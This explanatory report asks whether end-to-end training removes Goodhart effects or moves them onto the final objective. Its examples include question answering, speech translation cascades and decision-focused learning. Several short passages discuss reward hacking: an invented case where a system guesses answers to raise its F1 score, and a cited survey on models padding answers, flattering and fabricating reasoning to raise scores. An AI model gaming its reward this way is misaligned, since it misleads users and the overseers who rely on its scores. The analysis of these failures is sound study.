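# Does End-to-End Training Remove Goodhart Effects or Move Them to the Final Objective?

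## Separate training, end-to-end training and Goodhart's law

End-to-end training is a machine learning method that trains every part of a system together, on one measure of the system's final result. Separate training gives each part its own measure. For a self-driving car, engineers might separately train parts for finding lane markings, planning a path and steering, and they would have to decide what counts as good work for each. Such measures only approximate what the designers want, and they tend to become less reliable once a system optimizes them, which is known as Goodhart's law. Supporters of end-to-end training say that it removes the harm from badly chosen measures for the parts. Critics answer that the measure of the final result is also an approximation, and that optimizing the whole system may exploit that measure's faults more thoroughly.

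The developers of many AI products now face this choice, because the products combine a language model with search tools, code interpreters or simulators. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025) call such products compound AI systems in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*.

### A system with two components

Take a program that answers questions from a collection of documents. It has two components, a component being one part of a larger system whose output feeds another part or forms the final result. A selector reads the question x and picks documents z. A generator reads the question and those documents and writes the answer y:

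z = f₁(x; θ₁)  and  y = f₂(x, z; θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the adjustable numbers inside each component. Four quantities matter, and for convenience higher is better for all of them:

- L₁ is the selector's component target, the measure on which separate training improves that one component. Here it is agreement with human labels of relevance.
- L₂ is the generator's component target: how closely its answers match human-written ones when a person has chosen the documents.
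- L is the final objective, computed on the output of the whole system. Here it is the F1 score, which measures the overlap in words between y and a reference answer.
- V is the goal, meaning what the designers want from the whole system, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here it is that the person who asked comes away correctly informed.

L₁, L₂ and L are all proxies, measurable quantities that designers optimize in place of the goal.

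Separate training adjusts θ₁ to raise L₁, freezes the selector, and then adjusts θ₂ to raise L₂. The score of the final answer never reaches θ₁. End-to-end training adjusts both sets of numbers to raise L alone. Where every link in the system is smooth, the chain rule of calculus carries the signal back to the selector:

∂L/∂θ₁ = ∂L/∂y × ∂y/∂z × ∂z/∂θ₁

The three factors measure how the answer affects the score, how the documents affect the answer, and how the selector's numbers affect the documents. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm for neural networks, computes their product.

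Picking documents is a discrete step, though, and ∂y/∂z does not exist when a document is either in or out. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, set out the general remedy. The selector assigns a probability p(z) to each possible choice and samples one, the generator answers, and L scores the answer. The update then follows

∂E[L]/∂θ₁ = E[ L × ∂ log p(z)/∂θ₁ ]

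so that choices which led to high scores become more likely. The method needs only the value of L, which can come from any scoring program. The price is noise, which often grows in proportion to the number of sampled quantities. Subtracting a baseline such as the average score reduces the noise and leaves the expected update unchanged.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a question-answering system of this kind. A query rewriter, a selector and a generator all received the F1 score of the final answer as a shared reward. The rewriter also lost 0.5 points for producing more than four sub-questions, the selector lost 1 point for repeated or malformed document numbers, and the generator lost 0.5 points for an overlong answer. Another term penalized the model for drifting from its starting point. Averaged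 over outputs, that term is a KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved a model's output distribution and which researchers use to gauge optimization strength. The penalties on single components make this partly joint training, which uses the final objective but also keeps some component targets or limits.

Some systems pass the signal back as text. In TextGrad, one of the methods Lee and colleagues review, one language model criticizes the final output, another turns the criticism into suggestions for each component, and a third rewrites each component's instructions.

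### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, repeated in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In this report, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing a proxy weakens or reverses its link to the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The examples here apply them to the question-answering system.

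In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting the highest proxy value also tends to select favorable error. Suppose the selector's relevance scores are noisy estimates of how useful a document is. The top-scoring document will on average be less useful than its score indicates. If usefulness and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the document's lead over the mean score is noise. Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that the top-scoring document still has the highest expected usefulness.

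The extremal variant occurs when optimization leads to cases where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, a scoring model fitted to answers of up to 100 words may learn to score longer answers higher. A generator trained on those scores can then produce 1,000 words of padding.

Causal Goodhart effects come from intervening on a proxy that was only correlated with the goal. For example, easy questions tend to produce both high retrieval scores and correct answers. A query rewriter rewarded for retrieval scores can raise them by substituting an easier question, but this doesn't help answer the user's original question.

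The adversarial variant arises from other people pursuing their own aims. For example, website owners who want visitors can fill their pages with words the selector favors, and the selector's scores then reflect the owners' effort as well as relevance.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes the classification, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that "regressional" seems remote from Goodhart's original point. The regressional case still matters when choosing between training methods, because it can leave a system better than before but worse than its scores suggest. Each of the four variants can occur as easily when the proxy belongs to the whole system (L) as when it belongs to one component (L₁).

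### The claim and the reply

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) gave the classic statement of this claim in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. Their team at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained one neural network to turn camera images into steering commands. They argued that the network's internal parts would adapt to overall performance "instead of optimizing human-selected intermediate criteria", such as lane detection. They wrote that people choose such criteria for ease of interpretation, which does not guarantee the best system.

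End-to-end training should have an advantage on L because it searches over all pairs of settings (θ₁, θ₂), including the pair that separate training ends at. The highest L it could reach is therefore at least as high as the L from separate training. However, a real search can miss the best pair, and a gain on training data can fail to carry over to new data.

The gain can be large. *End-to-end optimisation of HEP triggers* (Clarke Hall, Xiotidis and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and end-to-end training on a trigger, the filter that decides in real time which particle collisions to record. Both versions started from the same values and used the same simulated data. When each accepted one background event in a thousand, end-to-end training raised the share of Higgs-pair events (from the gluon-fusion process) that passed a single-jet filter from 14% to 50%, and the share that passed a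 four-jet filter from 2.9% to 5.4%. Some components had been scoring well by their own standards in ways that reduced the system's detections, and they scored worse after end-to-end training. The noise-removal step let more noisy pixels through, though it dimmed them more, and energy calibration became less accurate for jets below 100 GeV.

The trigger is a favorable case because the simulation supplies the true label of every event, so L is close to what the physicists want. Even so, the detection rate for the same events fell from 21% to 19% on a summed-momentum filter that L did not include.

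For the car, the final objective was much further from the goal. The network minimized the squared difference between its steering and a human driver's, and copying a good driver's steering frame by frame was a proxy for driving well. Bojarski and colleagues noted that recordings of human driving weren't enough on their own, because a car trained only on them would slowly drift off the road. They corrected for this by hand, adding shifted and rotated images with steering labels that brought the car back.

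According to the reply, this mismatch between L and V persists after the switch to end-to-end training and may then do more damage. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that as training concentrates on models with high proxy scores, the selected models are increasingly those with a large gap between proxy and goal. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that the proxy score typically keeps rising while real quality stalls and then falls.

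An invented example shows how the claim and the reply can both be right. Suppose the question-answering program could end up in one of three states:

| Behavior | L₁ (relevance) | L (final objective) | V (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the passages that people label most relevant | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Picks the passages that the generator uses best | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Also guesses a name whenever the passages contain no answer | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

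Separate training favors the relevant passages. Moving to the passages that the generator uses best raises L and V by 0.10 each, which is the benefit that supporters of end-to-end training promise. A stronger search also finds guessing, because F1 gives credit for a lucky guess and none for an honest "unknown". Guessing is reward hacking, behavior that earns a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. With guessing, L is 0.15 higher than under separate training and V is 0.20 lower, so the proxy gap, the amount by which the gain on the proxy exceeds the gain on the goal, is 0.35. The move to guessing is also over-optimization, the stage at which further gains on a proxy lower the goal. A proxy gap can grow without the goal declining, as it does with ordinary regressional error, so the survey's description of the decline as a "structural guarantee" is too strong as a general rule.

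One advantage of separate training is that no component trains on L, so L can still serve as a fairly independent check on the system. Once L becomes the training target, the designers need another check.

### Three questions inside one claim

The statement that end-to-end training "eliminates Goodhart" runs together three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

1. Are the component targets gone? The training code gives the answer, and it is often "partly". Chen and colleagues kept their penalties and used a fixed document retriever, which retained whatever its own earlier training had given it. The particle trigger kept a calibration term with a very small weight.

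2. Do the components now work toward L? Removing L₁ does not ensure it, because the signal from the final result may be too noisy or too vague to guide each part. *ADOPT* (2025), which optimizes the instructions in chains of language-model calls, identifies the difficulty of telling which step caused an error when only the final output has a score. The evidence that training can overcome this is fairly good. With just a selector and a generator, Chen and colleagues raised F1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, from 43.1 to 47.1 by adding joint training to separate training. Some of that gain may come from the extra training itself. *PARM* (2026) tested two-stage systems with a reward model, a learned model that predicts how good an output is and supplies the reward in training. Reward models fitted to the final result produced better final outputs than reward models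 fitted to each stage.

3. Does a higher L bring a higher V? Neither of those experiments can say. Chen and colleagues used F1 both as the reward and as a test score, and their other test scores also compared answers with a reference. Only a measure of the goal that is separate from L can answer this.

### Ought's argument and the objections to it

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (April 2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, the organization behind the research assistant Elicit, argue against relying on final results. They concede that a builder can almost always do better with end-to-end training, "at least according to any one metric", but argue that the components then lose their separate meaning. Their example is MuZero, a game-playing system with one network that appears to model the world. Because MuZero trains all its networks jointly to predict rewards and good moves, that network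 need not represent the game in any way a person could interpret.

Ought preferred to supervise the steps, with people judging whether each one is sound. In reinforcement learning, this corresponds to rewarding individual steps (a process reward) rather than only the final result (an outcome reward). Ought's reasons were that some tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, supply no outcomes to train on, and that a system never trained on outcome measures has no incentive to game them. In 2022, Ought wrote that AI systems good at gaming metrics did not yet exist. That is out of date, since the 2026 survey describes padded answers, flattery and fabricated reasoning as strategies that models combine to raise their scores.

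They also expected strong pressure toward end-to-end training, and hoped that a system built from understandable steps could resist it. One part of the system would review proposed changes and reject any that blurred a component's role. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the post, doubted that anyone would adopt such a rule, because the people running the system would face the same pressure to improve the final metric. He thought modular systems were more likely to survive because of their low cost. For example, a general vision network can serve many robots, which spreads the cost of training it.

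Vendrov also objected that separate steps may not make systems easier to understand as they grow. Knowing what outcome a system was optimized for, and in what environment, might let him predict its failures better than reading thousands of lines of human-written code that performs equally well. It may also be easier to search automatically for inputs that break a trained model. Scarce human supervision might then be better used to specify the outcome. Another commenter answered that a system optimized on outcomes alone may misbehave in conditions unlike its training. Another concern in the thread was that nobody knows the right steps for many tasks.

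Vendrov's advice is strongest where people can observe the outcome soon and fairly easily, as with a recorded collision or a factual answer. An hour spent improving L then benefits every component at once. The advice is much weaker for Ought's long-range forecasts, where decades may pass before there is an outcome to specify, and until then a supervisor can judge only the steps.

### The decisions in order

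Someone choosing between the methods can take the decisions in this order, which puts cheap checks before expensive training:

1. Write down V, and choose a way to measure it that training will not use.
2. Test whether better component scores go with better system results. If they do, there is little mismatch for end-to-end training to remove.
3. Estimate how much L could improve, and compare that with the cost of joint training.
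4. Test whether L tracks V, including on outputs that score unusually high. If it does not, improve L first.
5. Decide how strongly to optimize L, and which components to include.
6. Decide which component targets or limits to keep, especially those that guard something L leaves out.
7. After training, measure V again and inspect what each component now does. If L rose and V did not, go back to the choice of L before training any further.

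## Testing whether component targets disagree with the system's result

A developer can check whether a component target is at fault before doing any end-to-end training. This requires only extra runs of the existing system, to see whether outputs that score better on the component target L₁ also lead to a better final result L when the rest of the system stays the same.

Researchers have studied this most closely in speech translation. The traditional design is a cascade, in which a recognizer transcribes speech in its original language and a translator turns the transcript into another language. Developers usually judge the recognizer by word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. L₁ is negative WER, since a lower WER is better. Most of the older studies use BLEU for L. BLEU measures how many short word sequences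 a translation shares with human translations, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The end-to-end alternative, a direct model, translates speech into text in another language without producing a transcript first.

### The test step by step

1. Collect a few hundred inputs that resemble real use. Freeze every component except the one under test, and turn off any randomness in the frozen ones.
2. For each input, draw several outputs from the component, such as five transcripts of one recording.
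3. Score each output on the component target.
4. Run each output through the rest of the system and score the final result.
5. For each input, compare the outputs in pairs, and count the pairs that the two scores put in opposite orders. Leave out ties.
6. Note how much final score the component target gives up, which is the best final score among the outputs minus the final score of the output that L₁ prefers.

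Here is the count for one recording, with invented numbers:

| Transcript | WER | BLEU of its translation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 31 |
| B | 15% | 38 |
| C | 20% | 35 |
| D | 30% | 20 |

Four transcripts make six pairs. WER and BLEU rank two of those pairs, A and B and A and C, in opposite orders, so the disagreement rate is 2 in 6, or 33%. Transcript A has the best WER and B has the best BLEU, so choosing by WER lowers BLEU by 7 points. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on half of all pairs on average, and with four candidates their first choices would match a quarter of the time.

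The test has to compare different transcripts of the same recording, because training changes which transcript the recognizer writes for a given recording. Across many recordings, WER looks like a good target, but some of its link with translation quality may come from the recordings themselves. A long sentence full of names, for example, is hard to transcribe and also hard to translate from a perfect transcript. This could affect the results of both papers that report the link. *Phonetically-Oriented Word Error Alignment for Speech Recognition Error Analysis in Speech Translation* (2019) describes a high correlation between recognition errors and translation quality, and *Listen, Understand and Translate* (2020) found that recordings with a higher WER usually got a lower BLEU.

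Noise in BLEU can also distort the disagreement rate. BLEU is unreliable on single sentences, and if it were pure noise, it would disagree with WER 50% of the time however good WER was. A second human translation gives a baseline, which is how often BLEU disagrees with itself when every output is scored against each translation separately. Disagreement between WER and BLEU well above that baseline counts against the component target. Noise also inflates the loss in step 6, because the highest BLEU score is partly luck. This can be corrected by picking the best output with one reference translation and measuring its lead with the other.

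### Wrong target or ordinary error

A cascade can translate badly even when its component targets are fine. If the recognizer writes "rays" where the speaker said "race", WER gets worse and so does the translation. Better training on WER would reduce errors like this. The target is wrong when a transcript with a worse WER gives a better translation, because further training on WER then pushes the recognizer away from the more useful transcript.

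Three comparisons help to separate the two:

- Replace the recognizer's transcript with a human one. The rise in L is the total cost of recognition errors. A large rise does not count against WER, since the human transcript also has the best possible WER.
- Compare the recognizer's own ranking of its candidates with their WER. If a more accurate transcript sits in second place, the recognizer has fallen short of its target, and the target may still be sound.
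- Compare WER with L among the imperfect transcripts, as in the test above. Frequent reversals, beyond what noise explains, are the sign of a wrong target.

*Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020) describes two further problems that can be mistaken for a bad target. One is that recognizers produce spoken-style text, often without punctuation, while translators mostly learn from written text. Developers can test for this by retraining the translator on speech-like text and checking whether the disagreement shrinks.

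The other is lost information, which the ranking test cannot detect. Depending on the speaker's intonation, "Will you have cheese or jam?" either offers only those two choices or mentions them as examples, and Japanese uses different wording for each meaning. No plain transcript records the intonation, so all the candidates lack it equally and the test shows no disagreement. A direct model could in principle do better here even if WER ranked all the transcripts correctly.

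### Word error rate against translation quality

In *Why Word Error Rate Is Not a Good Metric for Speech Recognizer Training*, He, Deng and Acero (2011) gave an early description of the mismatch between a component's target and the system's result. Wang, Acero and Chelba had already questioned word error rate in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, which found that a more accurate recognizer did not always improve a system that interprets speech, even when the interpreting component was unchanged.

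He et al. used 31 minutes of an English lecture (313 sentences) that two people had translated into Chinese. Their baseline cascade, with a recognizer tuned for WER and a translator tuned for BLEU on clean text, scored 33.77 BLEU. They then retuned three recognizer weights to maximize the BLEU of the final translation. These weights set how much the recognizer relied on the sound, the likelihood of the word sequence in English, and the length of the transcript. With the translator unchanged, BLEU rose to 34.77. Tuning the translator's weights as well raised it to 35.22, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from tuning the recognizer for BLEU instead of WER.

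To see why, they varied the weight on likely English. WER was lowest, at 19.6%, with the weight at 12. At 18, WER had climbed to 24.5%, yet BLEU was 1.2 points higher. One sentence from the lecture shows how this can happen. The speaker said "i didn't ever really wanna do this", and the recognizer offered two versions:

| Transcript | Errors in 7 words | WER | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| i can never really wanna do this | 2 | 29% | Worse |
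| i ve never really want to do this | 4 | 57% | Better |

Writing "want to" for "wanna" counts as two errors, but it helped translation because the translator had learned from formal text full of "want to".

This is good evidence of a wrong target, since everything downstream stayed fixed. But it covers only one lecture, one language pair and a type of system that developers have since abandoned. The gain of 1.0 is more trustworthy than the gain of 1.2, because He and colleagues tuned on half of the sentences and tested on the other half, whereas the 1.2 is the best result from a sweep.

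The "wanna" sentence also suggests an easier fix. A translator trained on conversation might handle "wanna" well, and the disagreement would then disappear even if developers kept WER. A ranking test therefore evaluates a target only in combination with particular downstream components, and developers should repeat it when they replace one of them.

They can also fix the target. *Better Evaluation of ASR in Speech Translation Context Using Word Embeddings* (Le, Servan and colleagues, 2016) modifies WER to penalize a near match, such as another form of the same word, less than an unrelated word. The new measure correlated better with translation quality than WER did. Optimas, a method for partly joint training, learns component targets from the system's results.

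Later neural systems showed a similar pattern. In *Worse WER, but Better BLEU?* (2020), a model that represented the spoken words by their meanings had a higher WER than a comparison model (44.4% against 38.6%) but scored better on BLEU. This is weaker evidence than the lecture experiment because the two models differed in more than their transcripts.

### The 45.35% figure

Min, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When End-to-End is Overkill*, used a sampling design close to the test above. They took their recognizer's five highest-scoring transcripts of each English recording, translated them with the same trained translation model, and scored each translation by BLEU. According to their text, only 45.35% of the transcripts with the best translation also had the lowest WER, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

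The figure probably does not measure WER, though. The table behind it sorts the candidates by the recognizer's ranking, which is based on their estimated probability. The recognizer cannot compute WER without the correct transcript. Its first choice gave the best translation 45.35% of the time, its second choice 16.73%, and so on down to 11.74% for the fifth.

Min and colleagues' examples look like ordinary errors too. The recognizer ranked "rays" above "race" and "distributed lecture" above "distributed ledger". WER would penalize both mistakes, so a recognizer with a better WER would also have led to better translations. They also report 36.0 BLEU for the "best" recognition candidate and 32.9 for the first one. If "best" means lowest WER, as the preceding sentence in their paper implies, then choosing transcripts by WER would have gained 3.1 BLEU points, and WER would be a fairly good guide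 to which transcripts translate well on this data.

A cautious reading is that the recognizer's first choice was often not the best one to translate. Computing the WER of all five candidates would settle whether WER was the cause.

Min and colleagues addressed the problem without end-to-end training. They gave the translator all five transcripts, aligned word by word, so that it could pick up the right word from a lower-ranked one. After an hour of tuning, their cascade scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 36.8 for an ordinary cascade and 38.0 for the better of two direct models.

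### Whether end-to-end training helped

*Sequence-to-Sequence Models Can Directly Translate Foreign Speech* (Weiss, Chorowski and colleagues, 2017) reported an influential early success for direct translation. It compared a direct model with a cascade, both trained on the same 163 hours of Spanish telephone calls with English translations. On the main test set, the direct model scored 47.3 BLEU and the cascade scored 45.5. On a second set of more informal calls, both scored 16.6.

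Two other results from the same experiments complicate the explanation. With human transcripts the translator scored 57.9, so recognition errors lowered the cascade's score by 12.4 points. The direct model recovered 1.8 of those points. When Weiss and colleagues trained the direct model to produce Spanish transcripts as well, its score rose to 48.7. Restoring a component target therefore improved the final result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the target caused the harm. The cascade's translator was trained without recognition errors, and that may have hurt the cascade more than the target did.

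By 2020, the overall record was mixed. Sperber and Paulik traced this to data. A cascade can learn recognition from any transcribed speech and translation from any translated text, both plentiful for major languages, while a purely direct model needs recordings paired with translations, which are scarce. Most developers therefore also trained their direct models on recognition and text-translation data. Sperber and Paulik argued that this can bring back the cascade's problems. For example, a model that learns largely from written text may make less use of intonation. They asked researchers to compare systems at two or more data sizes, since a ranking at one size may not hold at another.

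### Cascades and direct models since late 2025

Direct models now often contain a large language model that can already translate text, which eases the shortage of paired data. *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a test suite called Hearing to Translate and compared 12 cascades with 10 direct systems, 6 of them built around language models, over 13 language pairs. Cascades were the most reliable overall. In a small human evaluation of one leading system of each type, the cascade averaged 81.7 out of 100 and came first in five of eight language pairs. The language-model system averaged 80.4 and the older type of direct model 78.3.

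But these systems contained different language models, so the ranking partly reflects which language model was better. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) argues that a fair comparison needs the same language model in the cascade and the direct system, and tests this on question answering and classification. One direct system, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like a cascade built on its own language model. When both misclassified a news story, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. In 81% of those shared errors the transcription was correct, so neither a better recognizer nor a different recognition target would have helped.

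Papi and colleagues ran a matched comparison for translation that slightly favored the direct model. That model, Qwen3-Omni, beat the best cascade built on the related Qwen3 language model in five of seven comparisons. No lead was larger than 1.4 points on their automatic quality score, and people reliably notice a difference of about 2 points. Qwen3-Omni had also received extra training to connect speech to the language model.

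The evidence on noisy recordings conflicts. A direct model doesn't rely on a single transcript, so it should have its largest advantage where transcription is hardest. Papi and colleagues found this for translation: nearly all the language-model systems were at least as robust as the cascades, whose recognizers often invented text. Billa found the reverse for classification. One likely reason is that a transcript missing several words can still yield the right topic or sentiment label, but not a correct translation. In the December study, cascades were still more robust than all but one direct system on emotional speech, even though transcripts discard tone of voice. So far, there is little evidence that direct models make good use of the information that transcripts lose.

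Benchmarks from 2026 favor end-to-end models mainly for languages with little data. Maltais, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaS2ST*, recorded speech in four Nigerian languages and tested translation to and from English. The table gives quality scores into English for the three languages that the cascade's translator supported:

| System | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 54.1 | 42.9 | 50.6 |
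| Direct model before training on the new recordings | 14.6 | 20.6 | 57.0 |
| Direct model after training on one language's recordings | 54.9 | 52.4 | 60.3 |

Before the extra training, the cascade was far ahead in Hausa and Igbo. Maltais and colleagues describe such training only for the direct model, so its later lead may come more from the new data than from removing a component target. Google's Gemini 3.1, which takes audio directly, had no such training but outperformed both, averaging 64.6 across all four languages. Human judges ranked the end-to-end model last for spoken output, at 30.8 out of 100 against 65.7 for the cascade, though the end-to-end model was an older version with weaker translation.

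Two smaller studies have the same difficulty. *Listen, Attend, Understand* (2026) reports 0.24 BLEU for a direct model and 0.09 for a cascade, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the direct model was trained on 63 hours of speech. Direct models trained on only 30 hours reached at most 0.16. *Ti-Audio* (2026) also reports that a direct model for Tibetan beat its cascades, and attributes this to fewer errors passing from one component to the next. That explanation is plausible, but the study did not isolate the cause.

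For well-resourced languages, 2026 has brought no clear winner between cascaded and end-to-end systems. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami et al., 2026) evaluated 1,248 system-language combinations and found translation quality within a few points across designs. Judges of medical dialogue preferred a cascade of recognizer, translator and speech synthesizer 70% of the time. Developers also still choose cascades for practical reasons. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) cites the cascades' top results in the previous year's competition and the freedom to swap components.

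### Separating the target from the data

Most of these comparisons change the data, the language model and the training target all at once, so they cannot tell a developer whether a component target was the problem. The lecture experiment could, because He and colleagues changed only what the recognizer's weights were tuned for. A developer with a modern system can get close to that by training four versions from the same starting models and the same data:

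1. A cascade with each component trained on its own target.
2. The same cascade, with the translator retrained on the recognizer's actual transcripts, mistakes included.
3. The second version, with the recognizer then trained on the final translation score and the translator frozen.
4. The whole system trained on the final score.

Comparing versions 1 and 2 shows the benefit of a translator adapted to recognition errors, with the recognizer's target unchanged. Comparing versions 2 and 3 shows the effect of replacing WER. Version 4 adds any gain from the components adapting to each other. All four versions need the same amount of further training, or the later ones will look better just because they had more. Human raters should also compare a sample of the translations, since a system trained hard on a translation metric can raise its score without translating better.

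Repeating the comparison with, say, a quarter of the paired recordings shows how much the answer depends on the amount of data. If version 4 wins only with the full set, a team adding a language with few recordings has good reason to keep the component targets for that language.

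## Estimating the gain when the final objective is correct

Translation experiments cannot isolate the benefit of end-to-end training, because a higher BLEU score may not mean a better translation. Operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, offers a cleaner case. A predictor estimates unknown quantities such as travel times, and a program called an optimizer uses the estimates to choose the route or stock order with the lowest expected cost. The final objective is the actual cost of that choice. If we assume for the test that this cost is all anyone cares about, L and V are the same.

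Most of the theory relies on a similar assumption. According to *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (2025), the optimizer in the classical setting minimizes the true cost function.

Separate training here means training the predictor to be accurate, usually by minimizing squared error. Decision-focused learning, the end-to-end alternative, trains the predictor to reduce the loss from decisions based on its predictions.

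### Regret and the two routes

Researchers usually score a decision by its regret, as Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, explain:

regret = true cost of the chosen option − true cost of the best option

The second term does not depend on the predictor, so lowering average regret is the same as lowering average cost. Suppose two routes cost 10 and 11, and two predictors estimate those costs:

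| Predictor | Route 1 | Route 2 | Squared error | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.6 | 10.5 | 0.61 | Route 2 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 41 | Route 1 | 0 |

A has lower squared error, but B has lower regret. B's predictions are badly wrong for both routes, but the errors are in directions that don't lead to a worse choice. Exact predictions would score zero on both measures, so the measures conflict only because real predictors make errors and training has to trade them off.

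If route 1 also has a toll of 2 that the training objective left out, the true costs are 12 for route 1 and 11 for route 2. B still chooses route 1 and has a regret of 1, while A chooses route 2 and has a regret of 0. End-to-end training removed the harm done by squared error, but its choice of B now does harm because the objective omits the toll.

This example shows how a Goodhart effect can move to the final objective, but it does not prove that one always will. With a toll of 0.5, route 1 would still be cheaper and B would still be right. With a toll of 2 on route 2 instead, A's regret would be 3 and B's would be 0. A also succeeded by luck, since a predictor that gave the exact toll-free costs would have chosen route 1 too. In general, an optimizer that minimizes the listed cost exactly can lose at most the difference between the largest and smallest omitted costs, which is 2 here. The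 loss is therefore small when those costs are small or nearly equal across the options.

Accurate predictions do have the advantage of being easier to correct if someone discovers the toll later. Adding 2 to A's estimate for route 1 gives 12.6 against 10.5, and the optimizer chooses correctly. The same correction to B's estimate gives 7 against 15, so the optimizer still chooses the wrong route. The developers would have to retrain B because its outputs are no longer usable as cost estimates.

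Even with the right cost for every trip, someone has to decide how to combine regret across trips. Most methods minimize the average. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) instead minimizes conditional value at risk, which is the average regret over the worst cases, where those cases make up a chosen share of the total. A courier who promises delivery times might prefer this, even if the average trip costs slightly more.

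### Training when regret is flat

Let g be the predicted cost of route 2 minus the predicted cost of route 1. Without the toll, regret is 1 when g is negative and 0 when g is positive. A has g = −0.1, so a tiny change in its predictions doesn't change the chosen route, and the gradient is zero. At g = 0, the choice flips and regret jumps, so the gradient is undefined. Backpropagation therefore gives the predictor no useful gradient.

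*A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) describes the same difficulty for larger discrete choices. It also affects linear programs, which allocate resources under linear costs and limits. A best solution always lies at one of the finitely many corners of the permitted region, so the chosen solution can jump from one corner to another.

Mandi and colleagues sort the gradient-based remedies into four families. For some problems, such as dividing money among investments with a penalty for risk, the best decision already changes smoothly, and the developer can differentiate the conditions that define it. For a linear problem, the developer can add a term that makes the decision change smoothly.

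The third remedy is to add random noise to the predictions and average the results. If the noise in g has a standard deviation of 1, predictor A chooses the wrong route 54% of the time. Raising g from −0.1 to 0.1 lowers that to 46%, so training has a slope to follow. The amount of noise has to be chosen carefully, because doubling both predictions leaves the choice unchanged but halves the noise relative to them. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) regularizes the predicted costs and reports lower regret than standard training on two kinds of toy problem.

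The fourth remedy replaces regret with a surrogate loss that is easier to minimize. A widely used one is SPO+, from Elmachtoub and Grigas, which is never lower than regret. For these two routes it simplifies to

SPO+ = max(0, 1 − 2g)

A scores 1.2 and B scores 0. The slope is −2 wherever g is below 0.5, so each update widens the predicted gap in the right direction. But a surrogate is itself a proxy for L. At g = 0.2, regret is already zero but SPO+ is still 0.6. When a predictor cannot fit every example, the one with the lowest SPO+ may not have the lowest regret.

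*PolyStepOR* (Nguyen, Gust and Le, 2026) varies the predictor's parameters, runs the optimizer, and moves toward the variations that led to decisions that scored better on the objective. This requires no gradients and no record of the best decisions. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) starts from the gradient of the squared error and removes the part that cannot affect the decision. With two routes, for example, raising both predictions by the same amount doesn't change which route is chosen, so only the error in their difference matters.

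Standard decision-focused training solves the optimization problem for every example on every pass through the data, whereas separate training doesn't run the optimizer. With 10,000 examples, 100 passes and one second per solution, solving these problems takes more than 11 days on a single processor.

### How much regret there is to remove

The gain from end-to-end training cannot exceed the regret of the separately trained system, because regret cannot fall below zero. This bound is often too high, since regret compares each decision with the best one in hindsight. Suppose route 1 always takes 10 minutes and route 2 takes 8 or 14 with equal probability. The best forecast for route 2 is 11 minutes, so the best policy is to always take route 1. A driver who knew each day's travel times in advance would average 9 minutes. The 1-minute difference counts as regret, but no predictor can remove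 it without more information.

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the general rule for linear costs. Average regret is the regret of the best possible forecast plus the regret the prediction would have if every cost equaled its average. Training can reduce only the second part.

Prediction errors also limit the possible gain. With two routes, regret cannot exceed the sum of the absolute errors, which for predictor A is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. If the errors add up to less than the true gap between the routes, the optimizer chooses correctly. A developer can therefore compare typical errors with typical gaps on held-out data. If most gaps are wider than the combined errors, there are few wrong choices for end-to-end training to correct. If many gaps are small, it can correct more choices, but each correction reduces regret only slightly.

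### When separate training is better

Suppose a shop orders stock before it knows the day's demand, and each unit too many or too few costs $1. Ordering the median demand minimizes the average cost. The shop assumes demand follows a normal distribution, in which the mean and median are equal.

Separate training fits that distribution by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The resulting order is the average of past demand. End-to-end training chooses the parameters whose order would have cost least on the past data, and that order is the median of past demand.

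If demand really is normal, both methods approach the best order as data accumulates. After n days, the sample average has variance σ²/n, while the sample median has variance of about 1.57σ²/n. Near the best order, regret grows with the square of the error, so end-to-end training has about 57% more regret on average.

Now suppose demand is skewed, with many quiet days and a few very busy ones. If it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, the median is about 69. Separate training eventually results in an order of 100 units and a cost of $73.60 a day, while end-to-end training results in an order of 69 and a cost of $69.30, and more data will not close that gap.

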